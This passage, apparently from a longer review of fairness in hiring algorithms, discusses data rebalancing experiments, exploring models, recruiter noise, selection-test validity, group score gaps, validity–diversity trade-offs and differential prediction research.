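One likely reason is that the models were not given anyone's race, so extra copies of successful Black applicants could only change the weights on what people said and how they described themselves. If the answers that predicted success were less common among Black applicants in the training data, they were probably less common among those in the test data too. The experiments on standard datasets showed that weak proxies limit the damage biased labels do to a group. Weak proxies may also limit the benefit of labels skewed in its favor.

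The cut-off affected the Black/white ratio more than rebalancing did. Interview models trained on unaltered data had an average ratio of 0.87 when they passed half of the applicants and 0.75 when they passed a tenth. Equalising the pass rates in the training data raised these averages to 0.88 and 0.82. An employer that rebalanced its data and then became more selective could therefore end up with a lower ratio than it had before rebalancing.

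Hickman and colleagues worked on the training data partly for legal reasons. They think giving a finished model applicants' race, or using a separate model for each group, is probably illegal in the United States. They expect courts to accept changes made before training, because they read the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as allowing employers to make a test fairer while designing it.

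### What equal numbers added

Making the groups equal in number as well as adjusting their pass rates typically gave impact ratios about 0.01 higher than adjusting pass rates alone, and sometimes no higher. Only this part of the experiment concerns representativeness, and it is weak evidence that group size doesn't matter.

Hickman and colleagues point out that their design may have hidden an independent effect of group size, because copying the successful applicants had already enlarged the minority groups. The original file held about 915 white and 710 Black applicants. Raising the Black pass rate to 60 per cent by copying alone brings the number of Black applicants to roughly 950, more than the number of white applicants, so the second adjustment had little left to change.

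Copying records also adds no new information. If a file includes one woman who took time off to care for a parent, the model can't learn from fifty copies of her record how other women with such gaps would perform. The researchers also tried SMOTE, which creates artificial applicants by blending the features of two similar real ones, and got similar results. Neither method shows what would happen if the organisation collected records from several hundred more Hispanic applicants.

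A better reason to doubt that new records would have closed the gap is that the models were already about equally accurate for each group. Those that used both inputs agreed with the organisation's decisions on an average of 64 per cent of white, 63 per cent of Black and 64 per cent of Hispanic applicants. Yet their average impact ratios were 0.80 for Black applicants and 0.74 for Hispanic applicants. Better coverage mainly helps when a model is less accurate for one group than another, and by this measure these models were not. They were reproducing a difference in the organisation's decisions, and whether that difference was unfair could not be determined from the records.

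### A test with better labels

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, avoided part of this problem by using invented applicants. The applicants came from an earlier experiment in which economists sent 40,208 made-up résumés to 13,371 openings for jobs in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security in eleven American cities. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience, but the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers who ignored age would therefore have called back about the same share of each group. The employers called back 19 per cent of the youngest group and 14 per cent of the other two combined.

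The researchers trained models to predict these callbacks. The models were given each applicant's age group as an input, so they could learn to favour younger people directly.

The researchers then rebalanced the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who had received no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. Based on the published totals, this removed nearly three in ten of the older applicants without callbacks. This common fairness method is meant to help older applicants, but it reduced their share of the data from about 66 to 59 per cent.

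To measure fairness, they compared how often the model selected younger and older applicants whom the employers had not called back. A positive gap means that the model selected the younger ones at a higher rate. They first measured the gap using the employers' decisions as the test labels, as most developers would. Then, to repair the labels, they used a model to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback if the applicant were young and if the applicant were older. Using these estimates, they moved callbacks from some younger applicants to some older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal.

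| Training data | Test labels | Gap in favour of younger people (random forest) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Employers' decisions | 3.8 points |
| Rebalanced | Employers' decisions | −3.1 points |
| Rebalanced | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

After rebalancing, the model slightly favoured older people by the usual measure, but it still favoured younger people when measured against the repaired labels. With a neural network, the remaining gap in favour of younger people was 9.5 points.

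An example from Sariola and colleagues shows how biased test labels can hide much of the gap in wrongful selections between two groups. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people received no callback, and a model selects 30 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones. The gap is 10 points. Now suppose another 20 younger people were called back but should have been turned down, and the model selected 15 of them. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older people should have been called back, and the model selected 15 of those. The model has then wrongly selected 45 of 120 younger people and 5 of 80 older people, so the true gap is 31 points. The usual measure counted 15 correct selections of older people as mistakes in their favour.

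The error grew as the prejudice increased. When the researchers doubled the difference in callback rates, the rebalanced model appeared to favour older people by 3.8 points, but on the repaired labels it favoured younger people by 13.3 points. In another version, 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers liked. The neural network then appeared to favour older people by 11 points, but on the repaired labels it favoured younger people by 27 points.

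This is good evidence that developers can't judge a rebalanced model against the hiring decisions that made rebalancing necessary. It is weaker evidence about how much rebalancing achieves, because the researchers did not report the original model's gap on the repaired labels. That gap may well have been larger than 4.2 points, in which case rebalancing helped.

The repaired labels are also only estimates. The researchers meant to change the decisions that age had most influenced, but their published procedure picks the older applicants for whom being younger would have helped least, which seems backwards. Training and testing on labels repaired by the same method probably makes the 1.7-point result look better than it is. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. The random forest ranked a person with a callback above a person without one only 58 per cent of the time.

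An employer can't apply this repair directly to its own records, because its male and female applicants may really differ in experience. But the parcel company could adapt the idea by adding invented CVs, identical except for signs of sex, to the ones its recruiters read. It could then find out how biased its labels are before training a model on them.

### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

Copying and deleting records both reuse old decisions. In the interview-selection simulation described earlier, Li and colleagues instead let a model choose which applicants' outcomes the company would learn next.

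The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis and hired about 530 people. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but under 5 per cent of hires, so the data contained fewer than 30 successful applicants from these groups. A model that only looks for people similar to past successful applicants has very few examples from these groups to learn from.

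The exploring model gave each applicant the score

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus for unfamiliarity.

The bonus is larger for people whose features are unlike those in the training data. Suppose two applicants have a predicted chance of 10 per cent, but one has a common background with a bonus of 0.02 and the other an unusual one with a bonus of 0.06. If the bonus is doubled and added to the predicted chance, their scores are 0.14 and 0.22, so the second applicant gets the interview. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the results to the training data and retrained the model. As the data come to include more people with a given background, their bonus shrinks.

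The table compares who applied with who would have been interviewed. The last column treats Black and Hispanic applicants as one group and gives the impact ratio for whichever group did worst.

| | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 58.2% | 28.5% | 13.3% | |
| Recruiters' choices | 56.8% | 33.8% | 9.4% | 0.60 (Black or Hispanic) |
| Ordinary model's choices | 55.5% | 40.2% | 4.2% | 0.22 (Black or Hispanic) |
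| Exploring model's choices | 42.6% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 0.40 (Asian) |

Both models learned from the same starting file, with the same label. Their choices differed because the builder asked them to maximise different things. The ordinary model selected Black and Hispanic applicants for interview at a third of their share of the pool, and the exploring model at nearly twice their share. The ordinary model did not disadvantage every underrepresented group, though. Women made up 41 per cent of its choices, compared with 34 per cent of the recruiters' and 38 per cent of the exploring model's.

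The exploring model would have selected Asian applicants at less than half the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, creating a new problem under the four-fifths rule. That imbalance might fade as the bonuses shrink. Li and colleagues add that the gains for minority applicants would also fade if those applicants turned out to be weaker. A version of the model without race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

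To check their estimates of who would have been hired, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than one at the 25th, so some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. The applicants whom strict recruiters passed were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient recruiters passed.

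### When inconsistent recruiters help

Random inconsistency in recruiters' decisions can let a model improve on the biased decisions it was trained on. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, calls this inconsistency noise. The same applicant might pass with one recruiter and fail with another, or pass on Monday and fail on Friday. If recruiters are prejudiced but inconsistent, they let through some applicants of the kind they usually reject, and the company finds out how good those applicants are.

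Suppose recruiters have 1,000 interview slots, and for each one they must choose between a candidate referred by an employee and one who was not. They prefer referred candidates, even though only 30 per cent of them would earn a job offer if interviewed, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The company's file records who received an offer and counts everyone else as a failure, including people who were never interviewed. A model trained on this file then fills every slot with the type of candidate that received more offers.

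| Slots given to candidates without a referral | Offers without a referral | Offers with a referral | Model chooses | Total offers, recruiters | Total offers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 180 | No referral | 420 | 600 |
| 200 | 120 | 240 | Referral | 360 | 300 |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | Referral | 300 | 300 |

When the recruiters gave 400 slots to candidates without a referral, the model learned that they were better than referred candidates. When the recruiters gave them 200, the model selected none of them and made worse choices than the recruiters, because it applied their prejudice every time, while the recruiters sometimes made exceptions. When the recruiters gave them none, the model made the same choices as the recruiters.

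The model favours the neglected group only if

neglected group's share of slots × its success rate > favoured group's share of slots × its success rate.

If the two groups are equally good, the neglected group meets this condition only if it has more than half the slots, which it won't if recruiters are biased against it. A model built this way can therefore help a neglected group that is clearly better than the one recruiters prefer, but it completely excludes an equally good group even if recruiters are only mildly prejudiced against it.

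Much of the problem comes from counting people who were never interviewed as failures. If the file also recorded who had an interview, the company could train the model only on those people, as Li and colleagues did. With 200 slots, the data would show that 120 of the 200 candidates without a referral earned an offer, compared with 240 of the 800 with one, and the model would choose correctly. Even a little inconsistency would then be enough, provided that it was unrelated to how good the candidates were and the file held enough candidates. If there were no inconsistency, changing the label would not help.

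Bias among interviewers is harder to correct. Cowgill shows that if they mark one group down severely enough, no amount of randomness in choosing whom to interview will fix it. In the example, if interviewers failed more than half of the unreferred candidates who deserved an offer, unreferred candidates would appear worse than referred ones even if the company had chosen whom to interview by coin toss.

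### Cowgill's field experiment

Cowgill tested these ideas at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications, using the same crude label as in the example, which counted an application as a success if it had led to an offer and a failure otherwise. In a random set of cases, the model overrode the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview, and neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew it had.

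Candidates the model chose but recruiters would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates both would have chosen. They were also 18 per cent more likely to accept, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The company hired more women, more people from racial minorities and more people without referrals, experience or degrees from elite colleges.

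The biggest gains came from candidates whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The company had not rebalanced its data or corrected its labels. It already had a fairly complete record of applicants, and the useful part was the information it had gained by accident about people who would normally have been rejected.

The result does not mean that noisy data will generally remove prejudice. Cowgill expects models to reduce bias rather than eliminate it, and suggests that prejudice about race or gender may sometimes be too consistent for a model to correct, even where there is plenty of noise about college subjects or grades. An earlier paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), says that labels from experts may be worse for training if the experts are too consistent. Agreement between recruiters may therefore be a poor sign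 of good labels, since recruiters who share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

The experiment also suggests that an outside auditor who reads only a model's weights can misjudge whom it helps. A model can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced people if the recruiters it replaces would have penalised them more.

### Missing evidence on job performance

Most of these experiments measure success by whether an employer liked an applicant. Hickman and colleagues had no information about how anyone performed at work, so they couldn't tell whether a model that agreed with the organisation 1.3 points less often was worse at finding good employees or just repeated fewer of the organisation's mistakes. The applicants in Sariola and colleagues' data were fictitious, so nobody could find out which of them deserved a callback. Li and colleagues had performance ratings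 for only a small number of the people hired. Their models' scores seemed to match those ratings better than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters, but Li and colleagues describe the evidence as noisy.

Cowgill did measure productivity, but only for one job at one company in one location. That company wanted as many good engineers as it could find and had no fixed number of posts, so it could interview an unusual candidate without turning away a conventional one. The parcel company has a limited number of depots to supervise, so it would have to give up some applicants it felt sure of to try others. With 1,000 applications in three years, it would learn slowly from the ones it tried.

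The most direct test of a rule requiring representative data would be to collect records from many more real applicants in an underrepresented group, retrain the model, and compare its choices with those of a model trained on the original data. None of the four studies did this. The exploring model comes closest, but it chose people for their unfamiliarity rather than to match any population, and the researchers could add results only for people the company had interviewed.

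## Validity studies of selection tests: valid predictors and unequal pass rates

For about a century, occupational psychologists have compared people's scores on selection tests with their later job performance, which most of the hiring experiments couldn't do. Their work shows that a test can predict performance and still pass one group far more often than another, even when the people in the study match the applicants exactly.

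### How a validity study works

Suppose the parcel company wants to know whether a reasoning test would help it choose depot supervisors. In a predictive study, it would test applicants, hire some of them, and compare the hires' scores with their managers' ratings a year later. In a quicker, concurrent study, it would test its current supervisors and compare their scores with their current ratings. Psychologists call the measure of performance, here the ratings, the criterion, and it plays the same role as the label in training a model.

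A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and performance ratings. A validity of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. At a validity of 0.3, about 60 per cent of people in the top half on the test are also in the top half on performance, compared with 50 per cent for a useless test. At 0.5, the figure is 67 per cent.

The company has ratings for only 100 people. If the true validity were 0.3, a study of that size could easily give any figure between 0.1 and 0.5, so psychologists pool many studies in a meta-analysis. They also correct the result for two problems that make tests look less valid than they are.

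One problem is that two managers' ratings of the same person typically correlate at only about 0.6, and even a perfect test couldn't predict the quirks of one manager's ratings. The usual correction divides the observed validity by the square root of that correlation, so 0.25 becomes 0.25 ÷ √0.6 = 0.32.

The other problem is range restriction. Only the people hired have ratings, and if the company hired high scorers, their scores vary less than applicants' scores do, which lowers the correlation. If it hired on the test alone, the correction is

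corrected validity = U × validity ÷ √(1 + validity² × (U² − 1)),

where U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out, 0.32 becomes 0.46.

Range restriction is a problem of unrepresentative data, because employees are used to represent applicants. A rule requiring employers to study people more like their applicants would improve their estimates of how well a test works.

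### Why the estimates fell

For two decades, the standard validity figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a summary of 85 years of research. It gave a validity of 0.51 for both general cognitive ability tests, which measure reasoning and learning, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions.

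In 2022 four psychologists argued that many of these figures were too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that earlier researchers had estimated range restriction from predictive studies, where it can be large, and then applied the same correction to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies were concurrent. The employees in those studies had usually been hired on some other basis before taking the test, so their scores should have been nearly as spread out as applicants'. In the example above, this mistake would turn a validity of 0.32 into 0.46.

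The revised figure for cognitive tests is 0.31. Structured interviews fell only to 0.42 and became the best single predictor. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) uses only studies from this century and puts cognitive tests even lower, at 0.22. Discussing an early version of that analysis, Sackett and colleagues mention as a possible reason that fewer of the jobs are in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork.

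Critics have replied that the revision went too far. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new estimates are the old ones without the correction. That is a fair description, and Sackett and colleagues accept that an uncorrected figure is probably too low. They argue that it is better than a large correction with no sound basis. The true average for the older studies may therefore be somewhat above 0.31, but Sackett and colleagues explain convincingly why 0.51 was too high.

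Another reply concerns how job performance is measured. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports a validity of 0.49 for cognitive tests when researchers measured performance with hands-on tests, and 0.27 when they used supervisors' ratings. In one large American military project, for example, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer checked each step. Sackett and colleagues respond that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best, whereas ratings reflect what they usually do. Both may be right, and if so, a test's validity depends heavily on what the employer means by good performance. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further and calls any use of corrected validities for selection dubious.

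Validity also varies widely between settings. For structured interviews, it ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 per cent of settings, so an employer can't assume that its own interviews reach the average of 0.42.

### Score gaps between groups

Psychologists measure the gap between two groups' scores in standard deviations:

gap = (one group's average score − the other's) ÷ standard deviation of scores within the groups.

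When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If two groups' averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations, about 31 per cent of the lower-scoring group still score above the other group's average.

The table gives the estimates that Sackett and colleagues collected for Black and white Americans. A positive gap means white people scored higher on average.

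| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Biodata, scored from past data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness scale | 0.31 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
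| Emotional stability scale | – | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Biodata are answers to questions about a person's background and past behaviour. In this version, an employer scores each answer by how well it predicted performance among earlier employees, so it is the most similar of these methods to a screening model.

Gaps tend to be larger on tests that draw more on cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive-ability saturation and subgroup mean differences across predictors* reports a correlation of 0.84 between a method's saturation (how strongly it correlates with cognitive ability) and its Black–white gap, and a correlation of 0.95 for the Hispanic–white gap. Researchers have studied Hispanic and Asian applicants much less. Roth, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2017), in *Hispanic and Asian performance on selection procedures*, published the first pooled estimates for these groups on many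 common methods.

The size of a gap also depends on who took the test. Employees have already passed a selection process, which tends to remove low scorers from every group and so narrows the gap among those who remain. *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences* (Bobko and Roth, 2013) reports that many published gaps came from employees and understate the gaps among applicants. *Prior Selection Causes Biased Estimates of Standardized Ethnic Group Differences* (Roth, Bobko and colleagues, 2001) showed with simulations that even a sample of applicants can mislead if they took the test after an earlier screening step. Figures for the general population can mislead too, because people choose which jobs to apply for, and applicants for a job that requires a degree probably differ less from one another than the public does.

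A more representative sample nearly doubled the measured Black–white gap on work sample tests, in which applicants do part of the job. The usual estimate, 0.38 standard deviations, came from less representative data that understated the gap. *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection* found a gap of 0.73 among job applicants.

### From score gaps to pass rates

Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and an employer sets the cut-off so that 30 per cent of the higher-scoring group pass. That cut-off is 0.52 standard deviations above that group's average. If the other group's average is 0.5 standard deviations lower, the same cut-off is 1.02 standard deviations above its average, and 15.3 per cent of its members pass. The impact ratio is 15.3 ÷ 30 = 0.51.

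The table repeats the calculation for three gaps and three cut-offs.

| Score gap | Impact ratio if 10% of the higher group pass | If 30% pass | If 80% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

With a 30 per cent pass rate, any gap above about 0.18 breaks the four-fifths rule. Of the methods listed earlier, only the integrity test and the two personality scales have gaps small enough to meet it. The structured interview would have an impact ratio of 0.75 and the cognitive test a ratio of 0.31. If a screening model sends only a few applicants to a recruiter, even a modest gap will produce a low ratio.

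Representative data can't change this arithmetic. If 800 applicants from one group and 200 from another take a test, the measured gap will typically be off by about 0.08, compared with about 0.025 for 8,000 and 2,000 applicants. If the true gap is 0.5, the larger sample only makes the employer more certain of that. Testing equal numbers from each group wouldn't shrink the gap either, because adding typical members of a group doesn't change its average.

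More data could help if the scoring were flawed, for instance if an employer had chosen which biodata answers to reward using a sample with almost nobody from one group. But an applicant's score on a test with a fixed answer key doesn't depend on who else is in the data.

### What the gaps mean

An employer can't tell from the size of a gap why it exists. One explanation is unequal schooling and opportunity. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites research that racial gaps in job-relevant qualifications begin at a young age, and another study that found they could last 90 years or more without social change. On this view, a test may accurately measure a skill that some applicants had less chance to acquire, and using it passes on an inequality that the employer didn't create.

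A second explanation is the content of the test. In work samples, ratings of cognitive skills and job knowledge had an average Black–white gap of 0.80, while ratings of various social skills had gaps of 0.21 to 0.27. Job knowledge tests and structured interviews are about equally valid, but the gap on the knowledge tests is more than twice as large. An employer's choice of which skills to test therefore affects the gap. A larger gap doesn't make a test inaccurate, since the two tests may measure different skills that both matter.

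Others argue that the gaps partly reflect real differences in how well people would do the job. Cognitive tests do predict performance, and measures of job performance also show gaps. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found that these gaps were very similar in objective and subjective measures.

Even if the job-relevance argument is right, it justifies less than it may seem to. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, which is a separate question with its own research, then

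performance gap that the test predicts = validity × score gap.

For the cognitive test this is 0.31 × 0.79, or about 0.24 standard deviations. If the groups differed in performance by exactly that much, an employer that could select on performance itself, and passed 30 per cent of white applicants, would have an impact ratio of 0.74. Using the test at the same pass rate for white applicants, its ratio would be 0.31. The test captures only part of what makes a good employee, so applicants who are strong in other ways get no credit for those strengths.

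These explanations can all be partly true, and they affect whether the result is discriminatory. If the gap comes from content the job doesn't need, the test resembles the one in *Griggs*. If the gap comes from unequal schooling and the job does need the skill, the employer has a legal defence, although many people would still call the outcome unjust. Even then, an American employer could lose in court if it refused to use an equally valid method with a smaller gap.

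### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Employers who want both good performance and a diverse workforce have long faced a dilemma, because cognitive tests seemed to be among the best predictors of job performance but also had the largest score gaps between groups. According to *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, conventional wisdom held that giving these tests less weight would reduce adverse impact but also make selection much less valid.

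On the revised estimates, leaving out the cognitive test appears to reduce validity much less. Sackett and colleagues examined a combination of six methods: a cognitive test, biodata, a conscientiousness scale, a structured interview, an integrity test and a situational judgement test, which asks what applicants would do in a difficult situation at work. Giving the cognitive test no weight lowered the combination's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. Across all combinations with the same number of methods, those without a cognitive test were on average about as valid as those with one.

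Replacing cognitive tests isn't always practical, however. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit applicants who already know the job. Structured interviews take too long for an employer with thousands of applicants. Using past data to score biodata requires a large sample of employees. Cognitive tests are cheap and ready to use, and Sackett and colleagues still consider them the best available predictor of how people do in training.

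Adding a method with a small gap to one with a large gap also helps less than people might expect. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a cognitive test and a structured interview. Their gaps are 0.79 and 0.23, which average 0.51. But if the two scores correlate at 0.2, the gap in the combined score is

(0.79 + 0.23) ÷ √(2 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.66.

The combined gap is larger than the average of the two separate gaps because some people do well on one method and badly on the other. Their high and low scores partly cancel out, so combined scores are less spread out and the same difference between group averages is larger relative to that spread.

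### Choosing weights for two aims

The employer can instead vary the weights. The table continues the example, with 30 per cent of white applicants passing each time.

| Weight on the test for each 1 on the interview | Validity | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

A weight of 0.63 gives the highest validity. Equal weights give both lower validity and a lower impact ratio, so an employer has no reason to choose them. Below 0.63, the employer can raise the impact ratio only by giving up some validity. Economists call such choices Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other choice does better on one aim without doing worse on another.

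Cutting the weight from 0.63 to 0.25 lowers validity by less than 0.02 and raises the ratio from 0.46 to 0.60. Raising the ratio further to 0.75 lowers validity by twice as much, and the ratio is still below the four-fifths threshold. The employer can calculate which choices are efficient, but still has to decide how much validity to give up for a more diverse workforce.

*Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs Between Selection Quality and Adverse Impact* introduced a procedure to find such weights with many methods at once. Zhang and colleagues cite later work in which Pareto weighting as much as doubled the proportion of minority hires with no loss of expected performance. They also provide a tool that handles a third aim, such as keeping staff longer.

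Sample size does matter here, because weights that look best in one sample partly fit chance patterns and tend to do less well in the next. Zhang and colleagues report that, for a typical set of selection methods, weights chosen on 500 people lost at most 0.01 in validity when applied to new people, but up to 0.08 in the impact ratio. An employer that expected a ratio of 0.80 might get 0.72. Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, found that Pareto weights still usually beat equal weights if the sample had at least 100 people. The parcel company's 100 rated hires would only just meet that minimum.

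### Building the trade-off into a model

Machine learning can apply the same idea to thousands of features. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) tested this on video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organisation, which had teaching ratings for the 13,518 it hired. The model used 16,285 features of what applicants said, including whether they used particular words.

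Rottman and colleagues point out that words can act as proxies. If managers gave women higher ratings than men, the words "my husband" could become a useful predictor. To counter this, the researchers changed what training tries to minimise:

total penalty = prediction error + α × size of the weights + β × sum of (group's average score − overall average score)².

The middle term discourages the model from fitting chance patterns. The last term penalises differences between groups, and a larger β makes the penalty stricter. The researchers applied this penalty to race, sex and age together. As an alternative, they repeatedly removed the 100 features that added most to group gaps relative to their predictive value.

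| Model | Validity | Black–white gap | Impact ratio if 30% of white applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.42 |
| Mild penalty (β = 0.3) | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.58 |
| Strict penalty (β = 100) | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 features deleted | 0.418 | 0.073 | 0.92 |

The impact ratios here are calculated from the measured gaps, assuming that scores are normally distributed. The mild penalty removed a third of the gap, and the loss of validity was small enough to be due to chance. The strict penalty removed nearly all of the gap and reduced validity by 0.07, about half as much as deleting features did. The applicants and their ratings were the same each time, and the penalised models changed only the objective. Their impact ratios still rose more than those of Hickman and colleagues' models did after rebalancing, although the comparison is rough because the two studies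 used different applicants and labels.

All five researchers worked for HireVue, which sells video interviews, and they could measure validity only among people the organisation had hired. They also had to guess applicants' race using software that relied on names and images and was 87 per cent accurate. But a separate team has since obtained similar results. *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty in simulations and in six real settings. The penalty usually gave about the same validity as ordinary scoring, with a lower risk of adverse impact.

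Zhang and colleagues show why the trade-off doesn't disappear with better data. They assume a training set that is as large as necessary and perfectly representative of the applicants, and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. They prove that the best score for balancing the two aims is then

score = expected performance + λ × probability that the applicant belongs to the minority group,

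where the model estimates the probability from the applicant's other features, and λ is larger when the employer demands a higher impact ratio. In one set of their simulations, raising the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered validity from 0.48 to 0.37.

The formula can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two Black applicants have expected performance of 0.60 and 0.50. The stronger applicant's CV resembles those of most white applicants, so the model estimates a probability of only 0.1 that she is Black, compared with 0.6 for the other applicant. Their scores are 0.65 and 0.80, so the stronger applicant now ranks lower. When Zhang and colleagues required a ratio of 0.7 or more in the simulations, over a fifth of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected were rejected.

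Rottman and colleagues argue that their penalty is not disparate treatment, because the finished model never receives anyone's race. But if a model approximates the formula, part of each score is in effect a guess at the applicant's race, and a rejected applicant could argue that using this guess is disparate treatment too.

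## Differential prediction studies: whether one model fits all groups, and whether job ratings can be trusted

Many calculations about selection tests assume that a given score predicts the same job performance regardless of who earns it. If this is true, an employer can pool everyone's records and fit one model. Otherwise, a model fitted mostly to one group will mispredict the performance of the others, and more records from those groups should help. Since the 1960s, psychologists have looked for differential prediction, which occurs when the same score predicts different average performance in different groups.

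### Cleary's test

The standard method comes from the psychologist T. Anne Cleary, who studied how well the SAT, a college admissions test, worked for Black and white students at three racially integrated American colleges. In *Test Bias* (1966), she called a test biased for members of a group if it makes consistent errors in predicting the outcome it was designed to predict. She found no significant differences at two of the colleges. Psychologists usually cite the 1968 journal version.

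Applied to hiring, the method fits this equation to employees' records:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group),

where "group" is 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. The line for group A starts at a and rises by b for each point on the test. The line for group B starts at a + c and rises by b + d. So c is the difference in intercepts, and d is the difference in slopes.

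An analyst first checks whether the full equation predicts performance better than the score alone. If it doesn't, one line is enough for everyone. If it does, the analyst drops d to see whether the slopes differ, and then drops c as well to see whether the intercepts differ.

Suppose the parcel company gives its staff a reasoning test marked out of 100, and managers rate their work out of 10. Group A makes up 80 per cent of the staff and averages 60 on the test, while group B averages 50. Within each group, test scores have a standard deviation of 10. In both groups, staff who score ten points higher on the test are rated half a point higher on average, but at any given score, group B's ratings average 0.4 points lower than group A's.

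| Test score | Average rating in group A | Average rating in group B | Prediction from one common line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Here d is 0 and c is −0.4. The common line overpredicts group B's ratings by about 0.3 and underpredicts group A's by about 0.1.

Overpredicting group B's performance doesn't necessarily help its members get hired. If the company hires the people with the highest test scores, it will hire the same people whichever prediction line it uses. A line can also overpredict a group's performance even when hiring by test score rejects too many of that group's capable members, as happened with the cognitive test in the earlier example.

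### What the studies found

According to *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010), most researchers agreed for decades that slopes seldom differed between groups. They also agreed that intercepts sometimes did, and that a common regression line then usually overpredicted the minority group's performance. Researchers reported this for Black and Hispanic Americans, and for minority groups in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa.

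Validity is not always the same across groups. Berry, Clark and McClure (2011), in *Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests*, put the average at 0.33 for white people, and it was lower for Black people. But a lower correlation doesn't have to mean a flatter line, because

slope = validity × spread of performance ÷ spread of scores.

If one group's test scores are less spread out, the correlation between scores and job ratings can be lower in that group, even though each extra point predicts the same increase in ratings as in other groups.

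Rotundo and Sackett used US Employment Service records of general aptitude test scores and supervisors' ratings to compare white workers with two sets of Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues reprint the correlations and spreads, which are enough to calculate the slopes.

| Workers | Number | Validity | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17,020 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Black, smaller set | 1,212 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
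| Black, larger set | 6,296 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The larger set of Black workers had a slightly lower validity than the white workers but practically the same slope.

The size of the overprediction follows from two gaps. If the slopes are equal and an employer uses white workers' line for everyone, then

overprediction = gap in performance − validity × gap in scores.

McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, pooled 572 comparisons covering nearly 110,000 workers. White workers' measured performance was on average 0.27 standard deviations higher than Black workers', or 0.38 after a correction for unreliable measures. The cognitive test described earlier, with a revised validity of 0.31, predicts a gap of 0.24, so it overpredicts Black workers' performance by about 0.14 standard deviations. This figure is rough because the gaps come from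 different sets of people.

With the older validity estimate of 0.51, the predicted gap would be 0.40 and the overprediction would disappear. A less valid test explains less of the performance gap, so overprediction partly reflects what the test does not measure.

### The challenge to the consensus

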